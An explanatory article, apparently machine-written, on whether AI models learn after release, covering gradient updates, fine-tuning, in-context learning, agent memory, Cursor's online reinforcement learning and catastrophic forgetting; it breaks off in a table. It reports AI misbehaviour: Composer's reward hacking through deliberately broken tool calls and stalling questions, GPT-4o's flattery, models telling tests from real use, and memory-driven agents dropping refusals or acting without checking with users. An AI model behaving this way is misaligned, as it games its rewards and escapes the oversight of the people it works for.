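# Do AI systems learn only in controlled training? Learning after release, and retraining by people outside the developer's control

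## What does it mean for an AI model to learn, and what makes its training controlled?

Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) is built with machine learning, in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The resulting program, called a model, is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and returns an output. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which respond to text by producing more text, a fragment at a time. A company trains such a model for weeks or months, tests it and releases it. People often say that the model stops learning at release, so that all its learning happens in the laboratory under the developer's control and the public gets a finished product.

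Some of that is right. To tell which parts, we need a fairly exact idea of what learning is in an AI model and who can make it happen.

### Weights and the gradient step

The models behind these products are neural networks, layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly activity in one unit affects the next. The weights are random at the start of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with more than 100 contributing experts, describes training as a process that adjusts these weights when the model makes mistakes. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, similarly defines learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning of learning.

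A model with one weight is enough to show the arithmetic of a training step. The model estimates how many minutes a walk will take by multiplying the distance in kilometres by the weight, which is currently 10. The training example is a 2-kilometre walk that took 24 minutes. The training step then runs as follows.

1. Predict: 10 × 2 = 20 minutes.
2. Score the mistake. The score, or loss, is here the square of the error: (20 − 24)² = 16.
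3. Find the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes: 2 × (20 − 24) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a slightly larger weight would give a smaller loss.
4. Move the weight a little way against the gradient. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is 10 − 0.05 × (−16) = 10.8.

The model now predicts 21.6 minutes for the same walk, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. More steps on this example would move the weight closer to 12, which fits the example exactly. All the model has learned so far is the change in its weight from 10 to 10.8.

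Now a user asks about a walk of 3 kilometres. The model multiplies 10.8 by 3 and returns 32.4. The weight is still 10.8 afterwards, because the multiplication uses the weight without changing it. If the user replies that the walk took 36 minutes, the weight still doesn't change unless somebody uses that reply as a new training example and runs steps 2 to 4.

A language model goes through the same cycle with a different target. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) sets out this process equation by equation. The model reads a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next, from a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 to 100,000. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39,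 and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The gradient now has a component for every weight, of which a large model has billions, and a single step can slightly change all of them.

Answering a question uses only the first part of this cycle. The model computes its probabilities, draws one token from them at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, identical weights can produce different answers to the same question, so a changed answer is not evidence that a model has learned anything. Krishnamurthy quotes the relevant code from nanoGPT, a small teaching program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The code computes a loss only when the caller supplies the correct next tokens. A user's question doesn't include them, so there is no loss, no gradient and no update.

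From the outside, a model that has learned a fact in its weights may look just like one that has the fact in its prompt, so telling them apart takes an experiment designed to do so. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trains a model on 20 facts, one after another, then asks it questions that do not contain the facts, so any effect of the training must come from the weights. For comparison, the original model gets the same question with the fact placed before it. Even if both models answer correctly, only the trained one has learned the fact in its weights.

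Gradient steps are the usual way to change a model's weights, but apparently not the only way. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports on an experiment in which a 27-billion-weight model directly edited some of its own weights with the training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The work had not been peer reviewed, and the newspaper found no independent replication. Still, the experiment is a reason to define training broadly, as any process that changes a model's weights, whoever or whatever runs it.

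### From raw text to a released model

Developers train large models in two main phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text. Krishnamurthy puts the usual amount of text at 1 to 20 trillion tokens, and Bengio and colleagues describe runs that use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but has not been specifically trained in how to treat a user.

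In the second phase of training, the developer trains the base model further on examples of good answers. The model also produces its own answers, which people or automatic checks score, and later updates make high-scoring answers more likely. Safety training is the part of this phase that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as intended. It uses the same kind of update on the same weights. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that the weights that make a model safe are not kept separate from those that make it capable.

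During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Bengio and colleagues report that developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results meet the specification. The developer then releases one checkpoint. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative summarizes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and remarks that the freezing step is easy to miss. Freezing a model means only that the developer stops updating its weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can start updating them again.

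After release, the developer may well gather feedback, train and test a successor, and replace the model with it. Such updates come in separate steps, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that the released model learns nothing from its conversations with users. Between updates, the model should stay the same. Outsiders can't be sure of this for a closed model because, as the Initiative concedes, companies disclose little about how often they update. Users can also mistake other changes for learning. A chatbot is a system built around a model, with filters, search tools and stored notes about the user, and the operator can change any of these without changing the model's weights.

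Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. It makes up much of the developer's own second phase of training, but a hospital also fine-tunes a general model when it trains it on its radiology images. Fine-tuning costs much less than the original training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while according to Bengio and colleagues, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples, which a stronger model had generated. A common way to save resources is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The adapted model is still a different model, because the extra weights help determine every answer.

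The little walking model shows how fine-tuning can change more than the person doing it intends. Suppose someone starts with a weight of 10.8 and trains the model for one step on a runner who covered 2 kilometres in 12 minutes. The gradient is 2 × (21.6 − 12) × 2 = 38.4, and the weight falls to 8.88. The model now predicts 17.76 minutes for a 2-kilometre walk, which is worse than its prediction before it had learned anything about walking, because the same weight determines its predictions for both walks and runs. Large models have far more capacity to keep skills separate, but they also lose old abilities when they learn new ones, and fine-tuning can disturb their safety training.

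Who can fine-tune a model depends on who can access its weights. Anyone may download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4. (It need not be open source, which would normally mean publishing the training code and data as well.) A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and others use it as a service. Access also varies within each category. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels, from models that no outsider can use to models that come with code, data and no restrictions. The fourth level is a closed model that customers may fine-tune, and their example is OpenAI's GPT-5.

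### Three claims in one

"AI learns only in controlled training" therefore packs together three different claims.

1. The weights do not change while the model is in use.
2. Only the developer changes them.
3. Every change is tested before people meet it.

Some of the three claims can easily be true of an AI system while others are false. They seem to belong together because all three hold for the case most people have in mind, a closed chatbot that nobody outside the company can fine-tune and whose developer tests each new version.

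The first claim fails for social media feeds, which adjust what they show to each user's interests in real time. Transformer describes them as "kind of" an existing example of AI systems that learn continuously. These feeds are not chatbots, so they are weak evidence about language models, but they are familiar products that people use every day. The second claim can still hold for them, since the company that built the feed also runs the updating.

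The second claim fails when Google lets customers fine-tune its Gemini models through Vertex AI, its platform for building commercial applications. The customer picks the data and so influences what the new version learns, even though Gemini is closed and the computers are Google's. The customised version may stay unchanged after fine-tuning for as long as people use it, so the first claim can still hold. The third might hold too, if someone tests the result.

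Nothing in the technology forces people who retrain an open-weight model to test it before release. A hobbyist can download the weights, retrain them over a weekend and put the result into an app, and a user may be the first to find out how it behaves. The original developer's tests, however thorough, covered different weights. The developer also cannot step in afterwards, because, as Bengio and colleagues note, nobody can recall weights once they are public, and people can run them outside any monitored environment. The third claim can also fail without any outsider, when a developer ships its own update without repeating the tests.

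Some products let people other than a model's developer retrain it on feedback from its use. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, describes a start-up called Trajectory whose customers connect an openly available model to their work applications, collect feedback on how well it does and have the platform retrain it automatically. The founders say that a human stays in control of the process. That may be so, but the claim that AI systems learn only in controlled training refers to control by the model's developer.

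The gradient step is the same arithmetic whoever runs it, so "controlled" describes who holds the weights, who decides when to update them, and whether updates are tested before they reach the public.

### What a test result refers to

The arrangement matters because when a developer or a government institute tests a model for dangerous abilities, it tests one checkpoint. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) list the checks a released model accumulates over its working life: a benchmark report, a review by testers who tried to make it misbehave, integration tests and, increasingly, an external sign-off. Each applies to one exact set of stored numbers. The usual methods of teaching the model something new produce a different set, so they argue that the checks have to be repeated.

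An inspector who examines the walking model at a weight of 10.8 can truthfully certify that its estimate for the 2-kilometre walk is within 3 minutes of the truth. The runner's single training step changes the weight to 8.88, and the estimate is then off by more than 6 minutes. The certificate was accurate, but it covered only the model with a weight of 10.8.

A preprint by Liu and colleagues suggests that even very small changes to a model's weights can lower its test scores, although the study had a different aim. Publishers often compress a model by rounding each weight to one of 16 values, so all weights within a small interval around a value become the same. The team, based mainly at Sun Yat-sen University, wrote new facts into released models by moving weights only within those intervals. Rounding the weights again reproduced the published file exactly, so comparing the files would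 not reveal the update. In one run of six batches of facts, the first batch alone lowered the score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short scene continues, by 8.2 percentage points. Scores on three other tests fell less, by 3.0 to 4.7 points at the end of the whole run. The researchers decline to claim that test results for the released model also apply to the updated one.

A model with fixed weights can pass its tests and still behave unexpectedly in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release fail to predict how a system performs in the world, and they report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. With fixed weights, testers can at least go back to the checkpoint they tested and find out what they missed. They may no longer have that checkpoint if the model keeps changing, which is why the computer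 scientist Yejin Choi, whom Transformer quotes from the Davos meeting, warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for models that go on learning after release.

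## Can a model whose weights never change still learn in use?

A language model can pick up a pattern from the text in its input and use that pattern in its next answer without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. On its own, the effect lasts only while the text remains in the input, but software can save the text and supply it again later, so the change in behaviour can last for months.

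### Learning from a prompt

Suppose a user gives a language model these three lines:

```
2 km: 24 minutes
5 km: 60 minutes
3 km:
```

The model's training cannot have covered how fast this particular person walks. A capable model will still continue with 36, and it reaches that number in four steps.

1. Software splits the text into tokens and converts each token into a list of numbers.
2. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer starts with an operation called attention, which mixes numbers from earlier tokens into each token's list. The list for the last token therefore comes to hold information about the two completed lines.
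3. The other half of the layer, a small neural network, multiplies the mixed list by its fixed weights and passes the result to the next layer.
4. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability. With the two completed lines in view, 36 gets a high one.

The prompt changes only the temporary numbers the network computes, and the computer discards those afterwards. If the user opens a new conversation and types only "3 km:", the model has to guess again.

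### An update that no computer carries out

In-context learning looks enough like training that several groups have tried to describe it as a hidden weight update. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) credit von Oswald and colleagues (2023), among others, with showing this for simplified transformers on the toy task of fitting a linear rule to a few examples. When such a model processes the examples in its prompt, the effect can amount to a gradient step on them. Dherin's team, at Google Research, drops most of the simplifications.

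Their result concerns the point in a layer where the output of attention meets the first weights of the small neural network. Call those weights W. Call the output of attention A(x) when the model sees only the question x, and A(C, x) when it also sees the context C, here the two completed lines. As long as A(x) is not zero, there is a change in the weights, ΔW, that does the same job as the context:

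(W + ΔW) · A(x) = W · A(C, x)

On the left, the model has altered weights and no context. On the right, it has its original weights and the context. Many different changes satisfy this equation, and the smallest of them is

ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Here A(x)ᵀ is A(x) written as a row instead of a column, and ‖A(x)‖² is its squared length. The formula takes the difference that the context makes to the incoming numbers, passes it through the existing weights, and scales the result to fit the question.

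With a single weight, the formula becomes ΔW = W × (A(C, x) − A(x)) / A(x). If the walking model has a weight of 10.8 and a question arrives as the number 3, the answer without context is 32.4. If the context raises the incoming number to 3⅓, the answer becomes 36. The formula gives ΔW = 10.8 × ⅓ ÷ 3 = 1.2, and a model with a weight of 12 and no context also gives 36.

The researchers checked the full version in a 10-layer transformer they had trained on linear problems, and the two sides agreed to about a millionth. They also fine-tuned a model on examples it otherwise saw in its prompt. The error fell in much the same way as it did with the examples in the prompt, and the real weight changes pointed in much the same direction as the calculated ones.

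This does not mean that a chatbot trains itself while you type. Dherin and colleagues state explicitly that the hardware never performs the update, which is only a different calculation that gives the same output. The calculated update also varies from question to question. If the same context raises another question's incoming number from 6 to 6.5, the matching weight is 11.7 instead of 12. In general, therefore, no single retrained model can exactly replace a prompt.

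The resemblance to gradient descent is also weak evidence of learning. As the researchers point out, any series of added weight changes can be written in that form, and the result holds even for a network with random weights that has learned nothing. The comparison with real fine-tuning is better evidence that something like learning takes place, but it covers only small models on one kind of toy problem.

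### From one session to the next

The model itself retains nothing about this walker after the conversation ends, but the software around it can save text about them and add it to a later prompt. Memory features in ChatGPT and Claude work this way, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). If the saved text is "walks 12 minutes per km", the model can answer 36 again months after the original conversation.

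Document retrieval adds a search because a company may have a million pages, far more than fits in a prompt. Software finds the few passages closest in meaning to the question and inserts only those. A passage can be close in meaning and still wrong for the task, which *Beyond Similarity* (2026) identifies as a weakness of personal assistants that search their memories this way. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant in a medical practice. A diabetic patient asks about medication, the search brings up another diabetic patient's records, and the assistant copies them into its reply. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on cases where a stored memory could leak into an unrelated subject, and the median model failed 53% of them.

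Agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, often write their own notes. The notes might record a user's preferences or the steps that worked last time. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an agent that keeps its memory in plain text files, which it reads and edits directly.

A big advantage of stored text over training is that someone can delete it. Once a note is deleted from its file, the next session starts without it, whereas nobody can simply pick out of a model's weights what came from one training example. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents whose memories have gone wrong, attacks succeeded much less often when the researchers removed the memory.

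But deleting an original record does not delete what the system has made from it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues describe two emails, one giving an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other giving a colleague £25,000. A summarising program turned them into a general range for European staff, and the agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting both emails would leave the summary in place. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, treats a record of where each memory came from as part of the memory system, along with expiry and deletion, and this example is a good reason to do so. Deletion also cannot recall a message that the agent has already sent, or remove a conversation from a newer model that the developer has since trained on it.

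### Is it learning?

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) says "in-context learning" is a misnomer because learning requires a permanent update of the system. It attributes a model's success on unfamiliar tasks to patterns already in its training data. Other researchers use the word freely. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, apply "self-evolving" to agents that improve by storing and reusing experience while their weights stay fixed. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, write that memory lets agents learn from every interaction.

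The argument from permanence holds for a bare prompt, but it is much weaker for a memory file, which lasts until someone deletes it, just as weights last until someone retrains them. The argument from training data is partly right, because the ability to spot a rule in two lines of examples comes from training, but this walker's speed does not.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "the system" means the model alone or the model together with its files. Including the files is more useful for assessing the claim that AI learns only in controlled training, because people deal with the whole product, and its behaviour can change every day even if the weights stay the same.

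A more substantial question is whether text can do everything that weight changes can. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of keeping a model up to date, mostly on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Two change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's standing instructions and keeps the best version, and ACE maintains a playbook of tips. Four retrain all the weights. Of the remaining two, one compresses material into a small add-on and the other makes temporary weight changes for each input. Neither helped much with learning new tasks.

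In one experiment, the model worked through three unrelated subjects in turn (using software tools, finance questions and biology), with 500 training examples for each. GEPA gained almost 40% on the finance questions but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only self-distillation, a kind of fine-tuning in which the model's previous version serves as its teacher, finished at or above its starting score on all three subjects.

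Learning through text worked better for new facts. The researchers collected facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. GEPA scored highest of any method on the changed facts, with 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its score on facts that had stayed the same fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation scored lower on the changed facts, and its score on the unchanged facts fell by half, from about 0.30 to 0.15.

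The best evidence for changing weights came from a task with a very faint signal. The model read companies' annual reports, year by year from 2015 to 2020, and predicted whether the share price would rise over the next 30 days. Its accuracy started at around 50%, which is chance. Self-distillation reached about 62% on years the model had not yet trained on, while both text-only methods got worse on them. But plain fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, stayed near chance.

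A final experiment used chains of linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model completed no chain longer than one step. After the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger agent's successful runs, it completed 40.0% of the three-step chains. The playbook and the fine-tuning were used on different models, so we cannot tell from these figures which works better.

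A model can get a new fact or a working routine from text, but in these tests text was a poor substitute for training when a skill had to build up over many stages. I would not generalize that result to all models.

Larger models may make better use of the same text. None of the eight methods searched a store of documents, though that is an obvious way to keep up with changing facts. GEPA's forgetting was also partly due to the set-up, which carried a single prompt from subject to subject. An operator could instead save the finance prompt and load it again for finance questions.

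### When memory makes an agent less safe

Stored text can undo part of a model's safety training without changing its weights. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, using a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and drew strategies from them. The researchers then placed those strategies in its context and asked for harmful programs. The agent's refusal rate was 99.4% without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

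Zhao and colleagues tested whether prompt length could explain this, since models can lose track of their instructions in a long prompt. They gave agents built on seven models a memory drawn only from harmless web tasks, then set them harmful ones. On BrowserART, a safety test for browser agents, all seven carried out more of the harmful tasks than they had without the memory. GPT-4o went from 37% to 50% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17% to 23%. On another test, Agent-SafetyBench, the rises were smaller, between 1.8 and 6.7 percentage points. When the memory kept growing during use, GPT-4o carried out 51% of the harmful BrowserART tasks, compared with 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the memories.

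The content of the memories, then, caused most of the harm. Zhao's team read individual failures and concluded that the memories showed the agents how to complete tasks but not when to decline them. Adding refusals to the memory limited the harm, but the agents then completed fewer harmless tasks.

Liang and colleagues found similar problems in newer models when the agents wrote their own memories. Each agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the agent faced one of 100 everyday situations with much higher stakes, where examining the details would reveal a reason to check with the user. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking.

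| Claude model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 22.6% | 57.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 10.9% | 13.7% | 39.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17.0% | 16.1% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

For most of these models, the note did more harm than the full record of the same conversation, probably because the agents wrote down more than the user had said. An AI judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the original instruction. Reading the notes is not a reliable safeguard, because even those that looked fairly narrow led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest. The researchers designed these scenarios to provoke failures, so the percentages indicate how strongly a memory can affect an agent, not how often this happens to real users.

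Testing whether the risk grows as memories accumulate is harder. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the American energy company, from the period before its collapse. The agent's unsafe replies increased over time, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. The team therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and asked the agent the same questions with each copy. Violations that the researchers could trace to memory still tended to rise as the memory grew.

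The change can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every 10 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it and begun to treat refunds as the way to please customers.

A developer can save a copy of an agent's memory, much as it saves a checkpoint, and test the model and the memory together. But each customer's agent builds up its own memory, and adding a single entry, such as a record of a refund that was rated well, can make the last test out of date.

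## Do any deployed models have their weights updated from use?

Yes, some do, although the updates arrive as new checkpoints. Saved notes don't change a model's weights, but several companies also record how people use a model and train on those records. The time between a user's reaction and the resulting new weights ranges from about two hours to years, and a shorter cycle leaves less time for testing.

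### Conversations that train later models

In the slowest cycle, which is also very common, developers use people's conversations with a model to train a later version and leave the current one unchanged. OpenAI explains in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out.

This sharing is on by default for users of the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?*. Opting out covers only new conversations. Even after a user opts out, OpenAI may still train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a response in it.

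*Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users switched this on, but changed its policy in 2025 and may now do so unless they switch it off. Anthropic presents the change as a choice in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, since existing users had to pick a setting before they could continue. It keeps the chats of people who allow training for five years instead of 30 days, so a conversation from October 2026 could still be used to train a Claude model in 2031 unless the user deletes it first.

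According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google may train its models on saved chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on. When it is off, Google trains on chats only if the user submits feedback, which can include the previous 24 hours of chats. Human reviewers also read some of the chats, judge whether the responses were poor and suggest better ones. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

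Business customers get different terms. OpenAI does not train on data from its business products by default, Anthropic excludes commercial customers from its 2025 policy, and Google has separate terms for work and school accounts.

These policies set out what a company may do with a chat, but a user can't tell from them how many chats went into a particular training run, or whether a change in the chatbot's behaviour came from those chats.

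### A popular update that went wrong

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and user feedback was part of the cause. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's detailed account. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI had already released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new training and often combined many small changes that the company had tested separately.

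Part of this training was reinforcement learning, which updates the model to favour its highest-rated responses. The rating combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and helpful. The April update added another signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback on ChatGPT's responses.

Besides complimenting people, the new version endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI initially thought that several changes had each looked beneficial but had together made the model more prone to flattery. In particular, it thought they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

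A made-up example shows how a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

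OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and so did its A/B test, which compared results from a small number of users on the new version with results from the old one. But OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same feedback that had just helped to train the model, so it isn't surprising that the new version did well.

None of the tests required for release measured flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version before launch felt that this one's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its good quantitative results than to their impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. Its first explanation, quoted in the user forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

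The release reached everyone by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced the problem without any retraining. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it still had the earlier checkpoint and controlled the service people used to access the model. It has since promised to test for flattery before release and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch.

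### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, runs a similar cycle several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company uses reinforcement learning (RL) to retrain Composer, its programming model, on what customers do with it.

1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, and its software records how they respond to the model's work.
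2. The company collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. A reward is a number that is higher when the user seems to have been satisfied.
3. A training run calculates how to adjust all the model's weights so that actions with high rewards become more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to see whether anything has become significantly worse.
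5. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

The whole process takes about five hours. Cursor also trains Composer in simulated programming environments, but a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real use avoids having to guess how that person would react.

In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the customer's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These changes are small enough to be plausible, but they are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error, and nobody outside the company appears to have checked them.

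Composer also learned ways to score well without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. It sometimes has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward.

Suppose a model earns 1 point for success, loses 1 point for failure, and has a 20% chance of succeeding. A real attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. A broken call scores 0, so training favours broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting them as failures.

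The second hack was harder to tell apart from good behaviour, because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to put off risky ones by asking a question, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Nothing in the reward discouraged it from continuing to ask, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor had not noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

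Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk in this kind of training but is also more likely to be caught, because real users who are trying to get something done will complain, whereas a simulation just gives the model a higher score. They compare each attempted hack to a bug report.

This argument seems right for broken tool calls, which leave the customer with nothing, but it is less convincing for behaviour that users enjoy. The people who tried the flattering GPT-4o rated it well, so their feedback did not reveal the problem. The argument depends on the reward capturing what users really want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves.

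### Why the loop has to be short

Cursor first used this method on Tab, a smaller feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, which the user accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025). Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next training step takes between 1.5 and 2 hours.

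They explain the reward with a simplified version. Suppose Cursor wants the model to make a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.4 the result is 0.15, so making the suggestion is better than staying silent. At p = 0.1 the result is −0.15, so staying silent is better. The model learns the 25% rule from the rewards and is never given it as an instruction.

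To turn rewards into weight changes, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, and J(θ) is the average reward they produce. The letter s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action. The term π(a | s, θ) is the probability that a model with those weights takes action a in state s, and E is an average over many cases. The formula takes the change in weights that would make an action more likely and multiplies it by the reward. A rejected suggestion has a negative reward, which reverses the change.

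The formula works only if the suggestions come from the model that Cursor is about to update. After one update, all the recorded suggestions come from the previous version. To get new ones, Cursor has to release the updated model and see how users respond. Release is therefore part of the training procedure, and users supply the data for the next update.

The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

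### What happens if everyone can teach the model?

Cursor pools the reactions of many people before it changes any weights. A chatbot that updated itself after every message would be easier to manipulate, and people often cite Microsoft's Tay as proof. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. The company had promoted Tay as a chatbot that got smarter the more people talked to it, and blamed the outcome on a coordinated attack.

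However, Microsoft published little about how Tay learned. Some of the worst posts appeared because users told it to repeat their words, which requires no learning. It is unclear whether any of the others involved a change to its weights. Tay is good evidence that some people will try to corrupt a public chatbot, but it provides little evidence about what weight updates would do.

Transformer predicts that if today's models updated on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make them racist in the same way. It also predicts that enough updates from well-meaning users would make a model forget its original training. This forgetting is a large part of why continual learning remains difficult.

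### Catastrophic forgetting

Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) defines it as learning new tasks at the expense of old ones. It involves a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn something new, and stability, the ability to keep what the model has already learned.

The walking model shows the trade-off with one weight. Before its training step on the 12-minute runner, it predicts 21.6 minutes for the 24-minute walk. A step size of 0.01 lowers the weight from 10.8 to 10.42 and the prediction to 20.8 minutes. The estimate for the walker is only slightly worse, but the model has learned almost nothing about the runner. A step size of 0.1 lowers the weight to 6.96 and the prediction to 13.9 minutes, which is close for the runner but about 10 minutes too low for the walker.

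Models with billions of weights forget too. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of the 20-fact study described earlier. It measured how much models forget, mainly using Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights.

The researchers made up the facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After each fact, they merged the change into the weights and started the next fact from the updated model. In one condition, they repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, they used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They tested the model on questions it had not seen. Some were about the fact itself, and others required the model to apply it, such as how to turn solid Zorvathine into a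 liquid.

Right after learning one fact from repeated statements, the model could often recite it but not use it. Its score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders gave credit for just stating the fact than when they required a correct answer to the question. When it learned from varied examples instead, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

The models forgot much more over the full series. After training on the 20th fact, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1% of the questions about the first 19, compared with 46% for the model trained on varied examples. The results were similar for a second set of invented facts, at 2.9% and 36.8%.

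In another experiment, the researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the method for each part separately. How often the model could still answer questions about the first fact depended mostly on how they taught the later ones, as the table shows.

| Method for the first fact | Ten later facts from repeated statements | Ten later facts from varied examples |
|---|---|---|
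| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

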